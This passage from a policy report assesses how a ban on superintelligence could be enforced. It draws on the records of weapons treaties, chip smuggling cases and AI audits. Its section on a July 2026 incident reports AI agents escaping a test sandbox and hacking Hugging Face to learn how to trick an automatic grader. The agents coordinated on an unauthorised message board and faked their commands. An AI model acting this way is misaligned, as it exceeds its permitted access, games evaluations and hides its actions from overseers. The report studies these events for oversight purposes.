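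Even so, the remaining 1% could be dangerous. Of a stock of four million H100s, it would be 40,000 chips, which could perform 10²⁴ operations in about 17 hours if gathered in one place. The 1% probably has many owners, but a government might collect some of it or divert new chips. Publishing algorithms under Plan A would carry little risk if superintelligence requires far more compute than these chips could provide. But if somebody discovers a method that works on a few thousand chips, publication would give it to every secret programme at once, and the draft treaty's restrictions would look much wiser.

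Plan A would avoid the American rules on prior restraint, because it forces companies to disclose information instead of forbidding them to. But the Supreme Court has treated trade secrets as property, so companies might demand compensation for some extremely valuable ones. Cotra calls total transparency "a very tall order" because the world's most powerful companies would lose their most valuable intellectual property, and the United States would give up much of its lead over China. She expects governments to settle for a more limited system of outside audits, which METR is trying to develop, and hopes auditors will work more closely inside the companies.

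## The enforcement record of earlier bans and of chip export controls

Governments have banned dangerous technologies before, and some then ran secret programmes that broke the bans. Those cases give a rough idea of how long violators can hide and what exposes them. American export controls on AI chips are a closer test, because enforcers have to track the same hardware as they would under a ban on superintelligence.

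### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since March 1975, forbids countries to develop, produce or stockpile germ weapons. Britain's draft also banned research and provided for on-site inspection. Leitenberg told the US Congress in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014) that the United States and the Soviet Union deleted both provisions. A country that suspects another of violating the treaty can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

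Soviet leaders had approved a huge expansion of their own programme at the end of 1971, a few months before they signed the convention. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that also made medicines. Davis (1999), in *Nuclear blindness*, estimates that civilian work never made up much more than 15% of the activity at any of its 52 sites. Smithson, in *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs*, reports that the whole programme employed about 65,000 people. Davis adds that the Soviet government thought the convention worthless because it did not believe the United States would be foolish enough to give up its own weapons. The United States had destroyed them, but could not convincingly prove it without inspections.

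In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 68 people. A Russian magazine reported the accident that November, according to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat and refused to let independent scientists investigate. Western governments had grounds for suspicion, but they had no idea how large the Soviet biological weapons programme was until the director of one of its main institutes defected to Britain in October 1989. The Biological Weapons Convention had been in force for 14½ years by then.

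Exposure did not end the programme. American and British leaders and officials pressed the Soviet government to close it as many as 15 times between May 1990 and July 1991, and Mikhail Gorbachev repeatedly denied that it existed. Boris Yeltsin admitted it in 1992 and agreed to open the military sites, but Russian negotiators stalled until the talks collapsed in 1996. When Leitenberg testified in 2014, three military laboratories were still closed to outsiders. Experts still disagree about basic facts, including what weapons were built. Davis writes that missiles with plague warheads were ready before 1985, but Leitenberg reports no evidence of any such intercontinental missile.

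This history weakens the case for relying on informants to expose a secret AI project. In the previous section's example, a project with 200 staff had an 87% chance of a leak each year. The Soviet programme produced its first senior defector after nearly a million person-years. Most of its staff knew too little to expose it. Smithson describes four levels of access, and scientists on the second level believed that their work was purely defensive. But even if only 1,000 people knew enough, there was about one defection per 14,500 person-years. At that rate, a project with 200 informed staff would have a 1.4% chance of a leak each year. A rate calculated from one defection is very imprecise, and few countries watch their scientists as closely as the Soviet Union did. Still, a government building superintelligence in secret could copy many Soviet methods.

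### Inspectors who saw only declared sites

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids all but five of its members to acquire nuclear weapons, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that those members are not diverting nuclear material. Before 1991, its inspectors visited almost only sites where governments had declared such material.

Iraq joined the treaty in 1969. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq began a secret programme to enrich uranium. The programme mainly used giant electromagnets, a method the United States had abandoned after the Second World War. IAEA inspectors regularly visited Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear centre, to check the reactor fuel, while Iraqi scientists worked on enrichment in other buildings on the same site.

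The programme became known only after Iraq lost the Gulf War and the Security Council forced it to admit inspectors with much wider powers. A defector described the magnets, and in June 1991 inspectors photographed lorries carrying them away from a military base while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. In July Iraq admitted the programme, which had begun about ten years earlier and had not yet produced a bomb.

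UN inspectors also exposed Iraq's biological weapons. By Iraq's own account, the programme dated from at least 1974, and by the end of 1990 Iraq had 25 missiles with biological warheads ready to use. The inspectors learned from foreign suppliers that Iraq had imported nearly 40 tonnes of nutrients for growing bacteria, far more than its hospitals needed, and in 1995 Iraq admitted making the weapons. Smithson argues this disproves the common view that biological inspections cannot work. Even so, the inspectors needed four years and had powers that no country has accepted voluntarily.

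The IAEA gained more authority after Iraq. A 1997 protocol lets inspectors visit undeclared places and take environmental samples in countries that accept it. Inspectors had already used sampling in North Korea in 1992, and within months of the first inspection it showed that the government had separated plutonium more often than it claimed. But other governments could not agree on an effective response, and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006.

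Governments can also wrongly conclude that a country is breaking a ban. In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq, partly because they believed it still had forbidden weapons. Investigators later found no stockpiles and concluded that the nuclear programme had ended in 1991. A similar mistake could start a war under the draft AI treaty, which lets members bomb a suspected data centre as a last resort.

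### Declarations and unused challenge inspections

Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, must declare their stockpiles and relevant factories. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) routinely visit these sites. A member can also demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member's territory, and the other member is not allowed to refuse. According to Scher, no member has ever used this right.

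The Chemical Weapons Convention has had one great success. By July 2023 its members had destroyed every stockpile they had declared, about 72,000 tonnes. Most of it belonged to Russia and the United States, which had other weapons that were far more useful.

Undeclared weapons have been a much harder problem. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 under threat of American air strikes, after a sarin attack near Damascus had killed hundreds of people. It surrendered about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but inspectors soon doubted that it had declared everything and could not determine whether it had. In April 2017 sarin killed more than 80 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun, and UN and OPCW investigators held the Syrian government responsible that October. In March 2018, about five months after the OPCW confirmed that Russia's declared stockpile had been destroyed, a former Russian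 spy and his daughter fell ill in England from a nerve agent that Soviet scientists had developed.

In both cases the weapon's use exposed the problem. An enforcer of a ban on superintelligence cannot wait for that kind of evidence.

Governments have understandable reasons not to request challenge inspections. The accuser may have to reveal its intelligence, the suspect may have time to remove evidence, and the accuser looks foolish if the inspectors find nothing. The draft AI treaty also relies on challenge inspections, so its members might hesitate to request them even without the risk of a veto.

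### The gene-edited children

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls as embryos to make them resistant to HIV. Most scientists in the field thought any such attempt premature, and Chinese health ministry rules had forbidden it since 2003. The rules specified no criminal penalty, and compliance depended largely on hospital ethics committees. A Chinese court later found that He's team had forged an ethics approval and sent other men to take blood tests in place of the HIV-positive fathers.

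Several foreign scientists knew of his plans or of the pregnancy, and none of them stopped him or raised a public alarm. The public learned of the experiment about 20 months after he began recruiting couples, when a journalist found his entry in a register of clinical trials. By then, the twins had been born. The court sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally, and China has since made it a specific crime to implant edited embryos.

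He did not need a large factory or a government's protection, which makes this the closest of the four cases to a rogue academic with eight chips. He also wanted recognition, whereas someone who cared only about the result could have stayed out of the register.

| Ban | How officials checked | Violator | Time until exposure | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention | No inspections | Soviet Union | 14½ years | A defector |
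| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | Inspections of declared material | Iraq | About 10 years | Inspections after a lost war, and a defector |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Declarations and routine inspections | Syria | About 4 years | An attack with sarin |
| Chinese rules on embryos | Mainly ethics committees | He Jiankui | 20 months | A journalist and his own publicity |

### How AI compares

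Nuclear material is easier to police than germs because making it takes large, specialised plants, while germ weapons need much the same equipment as vaccines or beer. Smithson notes that the buildings show few outward signs of weapons work, and that telling it from peaceful work is hardly easier inside. AI resembles both, since a frontier training run needs a huge building full of chips, but researchers can test many new ideas on just a few chips. Scher judges AI research harder to detect than past weapons programmes.

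Nuclear inspectors have two advantages that inspectors of even large training runs would lack. The amount of uranium needed for a bomb depends on physics and changes little, whereas the compute needed for a given AI capability falls every year. Uranium also leaves particles that a swab can pick up years later, but a training run leaves nothing comparable once its operator has wiped the chips and hidden the weights.

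The main advantage of controlling AI chips over controlling nuclear equipment is that there are fewer suppliers. Iraq bought nuclear equipment from many Western companies, some of which did not know what it was for, whereas one company makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips. But enrichment equipment has few legitimate buyers, so an odd order attracts attention, while chip makers sell millions of processors to ordinary businesses, and a smuggler's front company can look like any other customer.

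Bans have also worked better for weapons that armies did not much want. *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol* recounts that President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, before any treaty required it, while under pressure over the use of tear gas and defoliants in Vietnam. The Soviet government saw more value in them. According to Smithson, Biopreparat's director thought they offered a surprise advantage for a tiny fraction of the cost of other weapons. AI would be harder to ban in this respect, because many officials in Washington and Beijing expect it to decide the military balance. A government would value superintelligence less, though, if it expected to lose control of it.

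That would require a fear that rivals share. Fear of an epidemic did not stop the Soviet Union from preparing smallpox for use against cities, perhaps because its leaders expected other people to suffer. American fear that China will build superintelligence first is likewise a reason to race, and it supports a ban only when each government also fears building it itself.

Intrusive inspection worked in Iraq because the country had lost a war. Neither the United States nor China would accept inspectors on those terms. Rivals have agreed to narrower inspections as equals. The New START treaty, for example, allowed the United States and Russia up to 18 visits a year each to the other's nuclear bases. Those inspectors mostly counted missiles and warheads at declared bases, which is much simpler than checking what 100,000 chips are computing.

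The speed of a violation may matter more than any of these differences. Iraq hid its nuclear programme for ten years and still had no bomb, so late detection was good enough. But a developer with 10,000 chips could exceed the draft AI treaty's training limit in three days, so enforcers would have to catch it while it was still collecting the chips.

### How many chips smugglers have moved

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate equals about a third of China's AI compute and about 3% of the world's.

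Epoch AI reached this number in two ways. First, it added up the cases in indictments and press investigations, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents, nearly 90% of them from two cases. It lowered this total to allow for false allegations and chips that never reached China, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling. Its central guess was that 25% of smuggling is detected, with a range of 10% to 80%, based partly on detection rates of about a quarter for tax evasion and a third for corporate fraud. This method gave an estimate of 530,000 H100-equivalents.

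The second method started from the black market inside China, where journalists had found roughly 70 to 100 sellers in 2024. Epoch AI multiplied a range of 38 to 150 sellers by an assumed 204 to 12,000 chips a year each, adjusted the numbers for 2025, and added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling, which gave an estimate of 700,000.

The two results are close, but their ranges are so wide that they were almost bound to overlap. Other studies provide little independent support. Epoch AI took its method of counting sellers from CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, which had estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. ChinaTalk based its estimate, equivalent to 452,000 H100s by the end of 2025, on the same work.

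Public records reveal only a small part of the trade. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found 50 shipments worth $13.4 million that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia, and 56 restricted chips that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought for $1.7 million. C4ADS thinks these findings almost certainly understate the true volume. If Epoch AI's estimate is even roughly right, they amount to well under 1% of the trade.

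Even a small amount of chip smuggling could be serious for a ban. At 40% utilisation, 660,000 H100s working together would reach the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about an hour. If enforcers had stopped 99% of the smuggling, the remaining 6,600 chips would take a little over four days. Those chips would probably have many owners, and collecting them would risk discovery.

Smuggling should be less common under a treaty that China supported. Selling these chips is legal in China, so dealers can advertise them and American officials get no help from the police there. Under a treaty, Chinese police could arrest the dealers. But if the Chinese government itself violated the treaty, the export-control record would be a better guide to what it could obtain.

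Controls can also fail without smuggling. Until recently, Chinese companies could legally rent restricted chips in foreign data centres. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the US Commerce Department issued an interim rule against this on 16 November 2026. A government that can enforce a ban may also decide to grant exceptions. In December 2025, the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. By May 2026, officials had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, almost twice the 466,000 individual chips that Epoch AI thinks smugglers had moved. None of the approved chips had shipped by then, and Nvidia has since stopped its H200 shipments to China.

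### Prosecutions and penalties

The largest prosecution concerns about $2.5 billion worth of servers allegedly sent from the United States to China through a scheme linked to the server maker Super Micro. According to the indictment, the scheme began around October 2023. Prosecutors charged a Super Micro co-founder, a sales manager and a contractor in March 2026, nearly two and a half years later. The contractor pleaded guilty in October, as The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* reported. Super Micro is not a defendant.

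According to the indictment, in December 2025 the contractor helped set up dummy servers and made false statements to deceive a Commerce Department officer who had come to check on machines that were already in China. Inspectors under an AI treaty would be vulnerable to the same trick if they counted servers without checking which chips were inside.

Another case took about as long. On 1 October 2026 the authorities arrested the owner of a small Californian company for allegedly smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers, according to the US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026). The servers allegedly shipped in 2023 and 2024 through Malaysia and Singapore, with paperwork that named permitted buyers (Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*). Arrests may discourage the next smuggler, but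 the buyers had at least 21 months to use these chips before this one.

Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, shows how a case can stall. Press reports cited by Epoch AI suggest that it imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. According to Lau and colleagues, Commerce Department agents had been investigating the company for months when Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and the case then passed to the Justice Department in late 2025. The Commerce Department says it followed proper procedure. It added Megaspeed to its list of restricted companies on 23 November 2026.

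Penalties have become substantial. Fortune (2026) counted nearly $420 million in fines and forfeitures over semiconductor smuggling to China in the year to May 2026. Applied Materials, which makes chip-making equipment, received a $252 million penalty for illegally shipping $126 million worth of machines. If half of the sales price was profit, and the company kept that $63 million after being caught, breaking the law would be profitable on average unless the chance of a penalty exceeded 25%. Epoch AI's central guess for the share of smuggling that is detected is also 25%. On these assumptions, even a fine of twice the value of the goods barely deters violations, though the threat of prison adds to the deterrent.

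The US Senate has also passed a bill to pay informants who report chip smuggling. *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* reports that the bill would offer them 10–30% of the fines collected, and that the sponsor's office knew of at least eight smuggling networks with deals above $100 million each.

### Knowing where the chips are

Congress is close to requiring location checks on exported AI chips. The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require a way to track the chips or monitor stocks of them. Leaders of both chambers have agreed to include the act in the annual defence bill, and the last committee chairman whose approval they needed agreed on 3 December 2026, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The defence bill has passed every year for half a century, but this year's is not yet law.

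The industry has given mixed messages about whether chip tracking is feasible. In March 2026 its trade association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, who supports the bill, says Nvidia representatives privately told him the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

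Officials could satisfy the act with periodic audits instead of more demanding technology, such as signals that reveal a chip's location. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the March 2026 version does not require these audits to be random or unannounced, and allows up to a year before chips need any security mechanism. Rehman has no legal training, but the dummy servers support her concern about audits that are announced or predictable.

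Acting on its own, Nvidia announced on 30 November that specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States must install its free Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The software can confirm a processor's identity and location during government inspections, so an empty dummy server should not fool it. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the software covers more than 100,000 processors and that Nvidia also plans physical checks. Those processors probably make up around 1% of the world's AI compute. Nvidia has not disclosed any penalty for customers who refuse.

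This is the first large trial of the kind of tracking a treaty would need, and it will soon produce useful evidence. If Nvidia compares the software's records with its sales, it will be able to identify chips that never report. But the software is meant to show where a chip is, and an inspector could not use it to determine whether the chip was training a forbidden model.

### The cases missing from the record

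These detection times come only from violations that somebody exposed, so the typical violator probably goes undetected for longer than the table suggests. The Soviet programme might have stayed hidden for many more years if one institute director had not defected in 1989. Epoch AI tries to correct for undetected violations of chip export controls, although it has to guess the size of the correction. Nobody can make even that guess with any confidence for secret weapons programmes.

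Success is also hard to measure. Most members of these treaties appear to comply, but many never wanted the weapons, so their compliance is little evidence of how well enforcement works. Governments also tend to ban what they are ready to give up. A convention in force since 1978 forbids armies to use the weather or other natural processes as weapons, and no country is known to have broken it. But hardly anyone had tried to build such weapons before then, apart from American cloud seeding over Vietnam. A ban on superintelligence would apply to something that several rich companies are already trying to build.

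These four cases also can't establish the probability that a ban will be violated. Each of the four bans had at least one violator, but even in a random sample, that result would be consistent with just under 50% of all bans being violated. The sample is not random, because historians are more likely to study a ban that somebody broke.

A single case can still disprove a general claim. Biopreparat disproved the claim that a secret programme with tens of thousands of staff must soon leak. Iraq disproved the claim that inspecting declared sites is enough, and later showed that inspectors with broad powers can find what a government is determined to hide. North Korea shows that other countries may fail to act even when inspectors catch a violation early. However, none of these programmes could have finished its work in a few weeks with equipment that ordinary businesses buy.

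## What audits and incident reports have found so far

Audits and incident reports have a much shorter record than bans. California's reporting law has been in force for less than a year, and Illinois will not require audits until 2028. Most of the evidence comes from the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 and from two investigations by METR, one into that incident and one into the pace of research at Anthropic.

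### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes an intrusion into part of the company's systems by an AI system working on its own. The intruder reached some internal data and login credentials. Hugging Face had found it earlier that week and shut it out. The company did not name the AI system's owner.

Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models were responsible. It had been testing how well they could hack. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks and confined the models to an environment with no direct route to the internet. The models got out and broke into Hugging Face to look for material about the test.

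OpenAI did not connect the attack to its own testing until days after Hugging Face had stopped the attack. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of OpenAI, puts the delay at a week and says OpenAI made the connection only after Hugging Face went public. Sanders's office counted nearly two weeks, apparently from the start of the attack to OpenAI's disclosure.

The attack did little damage. The models were active inside Hugging Face for about two and a half days, and the only customer content they opened was five datasets that seemed to relate to hacking tests, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*.

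After Hugging Face went public, OpenAI came forward sooner than California's 15-day deadline would have required, but an earlier warning would have been more useful. OpenAI's agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, had been leaving each other messages on an unauthorised board since 12 May. According to Not For Private Gain, the board stayed up until early July, and the agents found another way to communicate three days after it was removed. Mission Local reports that OpenAI has acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May.

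If companies had been required to report near misses, officials could have learned of the message board about eight weeks before the attack. This is the best evidence so far for incident reporting, because a smaller failure came before a larger one of the same kind. But OpenAI already knew about some of the activity, and the attack happened anyway. A report would have helped only if somebody outside the company had understood it and pressed OpenAI to fix the problem.

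Anthropic and Meta disclosed their own breakouts within days, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Perhaps OpenAI's example made it easier to come forward or prompted them to search their own records. Voluntary disclosure still left gaps. In September, Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the May hijacking of a German website, which the company had not made public.

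### What METR's investigators could see

On 29 July OpenAI agreed to let outsiders investigate. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), came out on 26 August. They had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and private reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the main message board. They also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers.

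About 1,200 agents had used the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% were copies of an unreleased research model, and most of the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public. Of the 533 agents already on the board when the attack began, more than 90% took part. They recognised the attack was outside their assigned tasks, but they thought it would help the group and were inclined to help their peers.

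Wijk and colleagues also found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was marked, so that they could trick the automatic marker. Hugging Face and OpenAI had first thought that the agents were trying to get the answers. Many of the agents had been given impossible tasks, which the test's creators had included by mistake. Developers can fix such tasks, which give an agent a strong reason to look for ways to cheat.

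In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent faked actions, appearing to run one command while running another. All the examples the investigators found were small experiments, but they might have missed more thorough fakes.

The investigation was originally planned as two days on site, and at first the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected. After they pointed out that the data was incomplete, OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them a much larger set. They believe the final set covers a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. OpenAI had no obligation to provide it, and if the company had kept to the original plan, the public report would have been much less reliable.

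There was too much material for three people to read. If each transcript contained a million words, one person would need more than 40 years of full-time work to read them all, so the investigators had AI agents do most of the reading, using about $400,000 worth of free computing credit from OpenAI. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. They made many mistakes, including overlooking a large amount of data for one chart, and tended to describe the attackers' behaviour too charitably. Wijk and colleagues did not catch the model lying, but they are not confident that they would have noticed. An obvious check would be to repeat the analysis with another company's model.

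OpenAI also limited what the investigators could examine. They answered seven agreed questions about the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the message boards in May and the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure. They also could not examine OpenAI's safeguards, its handling of the incident or its planned repairs. Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, told Mission Local that the report was good but did not cover OpenAI's organisational failures. The report provides strong evidence about what the agents did, but almost none about whether OpenAI had been careless, which a regulator would most want to know.

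### What the authorities did

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services said the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a compulsory report. Two legal researchers, Arnold and Llerena (2026), had already given a possible reason in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. They thought that only the rule on deception could apply, and that its requirement of a materially higher risk of catastrophe would be the hardest part to meet.

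They wrote in July, and Snow spoke 16 days before METR published its evidence of faked transcripts. That evidence strengthens the case that the agents used deception, although they were trying to fool an automatic grader, not a person. It does not settle how much the risk of catastrophe had increased. The state therefore had to decide without the facts a full report would have contained whether OpenAI had to file one. Arnold and Llerena describe this as the basic flaw in the law. They would require reports whenever a company loses control of a model or somebody steals one, even if nobody gets hurt. A company could send a short notice first and the details once the emergency was over.

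Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader bill in 2024 that would have required annual outside audits. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, believes it would have covered the break-in. OpenAI opposed the bill but has since asked California to strengthen the law that replaced it.

Members of Congress demanded records from OpenAI without much success. Fifteen states jointly sought answers from the company (Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September, served OpenAI with a subpoena in October and sued the company on 16 November (IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*).

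The suit relies on two general laws, one against unfair business practices and one against public nuisances. Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about safety. He wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them. OpenAI's spokesman replied that the suit appears to single out one company over a problem every major AI lab has identified, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He added that OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports. No court has ruled on the allegations.

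OpenAI told the state's investigators that its agents had escaped its control in tests more than 80 times. The company had made only 27 of these incidents public when the state sued, according to the complaint as IBTimes UK reports it. Some of the others may have been trivial, and the total is not a count of successful attacks. But officials who could compel answers learned of incidents that four months of voluntary disclosure had not revealed.

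The state is also seeking $2,500 per violation from each of the two named defendants. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be $400,000, about the value of the computing credit METR's investigators used. The court could count violations differently. An order to change OpenAI's testing would probably cost the company far more than these penalties.

The complaint also alleges that on 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its security, an agent escaped its test environment and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI allegedly detected this within minutes, whereas it had taken days to trace the July attack to its own models. However, the training run did not stop automatically and continued for two more hours before human reviewers stepped in. If the account is accurate, OpenAI had become much faster at detecting such incidents but was still slow to respond.

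### How many incidents companies report

California has not published how many incident reports it has received. The California Legislature's *SB 53* exempts individual reports from public records requests, and the state's first annual summary, which will not name companies, is not due until 2027. There is no public count of reports under the European rules either, and the European Commission has only been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since August 2026.

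It is also uncertain whether companies are obeying the rest of California's law. Fortune (2026) reported that in February a watchdog, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing a coding model without the special safeguards that its own published framework required. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said it was still "unclear" whether anyone was complying.

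Even if companies reported honestly, an annual total would be hard to interpret. Few reports could mean that incidents are rare, that the definition is too narrow, or that companies fail to recognise incidents. In 2012 the US health department's inspector general compared hospitals' incident systems with patients' medical records and found that the systems had captured only about 14% of the cases in which care had harmed a patient, often because staff did not realise that an event counted. AI companies have to make harder judgements, because they may need to decide whether a model was being deceptive.

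METR has proposed that companies routinely log every incident in which an agent misbehaved, and that independent researchers investigate the most serious ones or at least review the company's investigation (The Decoder). An auditor could then check the log for cases that the company had wrongly dismissed. Nobody could tell from the official reports alone how many cases were missing.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

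METR's other investigation, which did not follow an accident, ran from 12 August to 29 October. METR staff examined how fast Anthropic was improving its models and how much AI was contributing. They saw test scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and efficiency, internal surveys, and records of how much code the company produced. They also conducted about 15 interviews with key staff, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary on the report. Anthropic excluded some particularly sensitive topics and withheld a few pieces of information.

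METR published its findings on 5 November. Scores on Anthropic's index of model capability had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). After considering the other evidence, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Anthropic's compute use was still growing, but no faster than before. METR's best guess was that AI's help with research accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, though it called this number very uncertain (Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026)).

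Auditors have to judge the evidence they collect, including interviews and surveys. Employees using Anthropic's best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. METR gave this estimate very little weight because people had answered quickly in informal polls, and because a programmer who writes code 12 times as fast does not make the whole company 12 times as fast.

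Access to unreleased models improved METR's estimate, but not dramatically. Anthropic had already published a figure of 1.7, and METR's was higher because it included newer models, but the difference is well within the margin of error. METR contributed more by independently checking the company's claim and ruling out compute as the explanation, which it could not have done from published scores.

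METR also found fault with Anthropic's August risk report, in which the company said that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI (Benzinga (2026)). METR compared the public report with a private version and other internal data, and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration" (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)).

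METR's numbers and Anthropic's are closer than this criticism suggests. If progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then without AI progress would be 1.2 times the old rate. AI would therefore be speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7, which is still less than two. METR's objection is to the overall impression the report gave, and outsiders cannot judge that without seeing the private version.

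### The evidence that Anthropic redacted

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its general conclusions and disclose that they depended on hidden material. It acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgement more than was ideal. Researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to interpret the hidden evidence.

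Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, defended the redactions. He wrote that METR had had "complete independence to form their own conclusions", many of which matched his own. Publishing exactly what was driving the acceleration would have revealed commercial secrets. He also thought it would have helped other developers go faster, which would have worsened the risk METR was warning about. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

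His argument about risk is a reasonable one against publishing the full report. If better algorithms are behind much of the progress, a detailed account of them would help competitors and secret programmes. But that is not a reason to withhold the report from a government agency that could keep it confidential. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress subpoena it. Officials could then have a second group of experts check METR's reading of the evidence without publishing it.

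METR's investigation at OpenAI covered only a narrow set of questions, though METR could publish nearly everything that mattered to its conclusions. At Anthropic, it could ask about the whole research process but had to withhold most of its best evidence. Each company set the terms of its investigation, and a law could require broader access and fuller reporting than either agreement allowed.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

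METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from the companies it assesses, although it accepts free access to their models. It still needs their permission to investigate. Wijk and colleagues stand by their conclusions but admit that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some of their decisions while drafting and editing.

METR has published criticism despite this pressure. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and found that the company had generally presented its evidence clearly. Two months later, METR (2026) reviewed another Anthropic risk report and found that the section on AI research did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the company had relied on a staff survey with too few respondents and imprecise questions. METR is funded by donations, so its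 record does not guarantee that commercial auditors, who would lose income if a client left, would be as willing to criticize.

Under the White House Accord, companies hire their own auditors. The best evidence on this arrangement comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested an alternative in a two-year randomised trial with 473 factories, published in 2013. Some factories kept choosing and paying their own auditors. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund, and had some of their measurements repeated. In the second year, these auditors also earned more for accurate work.

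Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, when the true figure was 59%. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the limits. The better audits also led factories to reduce their pollution.

Governments could copy the assignment and the central fund for AI without much difficulty. Repeating the measurements would be harder, because there is no agreed instrument for measuring how dangerous a model is, as there is for a second inspector checking a chimney. A regulator could still give two teams the same transcripts and compare their conclusions.

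Publicity can also make enforcement more effective. In 2009 the US workplace safety agency began issuing press releases about employers whose fines exceeded a certain amount. In a 2020 study, the economist Matthew Johnson compared cases just above and just below that amount. He found that one press release improved compliance at other workplaces as much as 210 inspections would have, and that injuries fell too. California gives up most of this effect by keeping incident reports confidential. The effect might be smaller for AI, because there are few frontier developers and they already watch one another closely.

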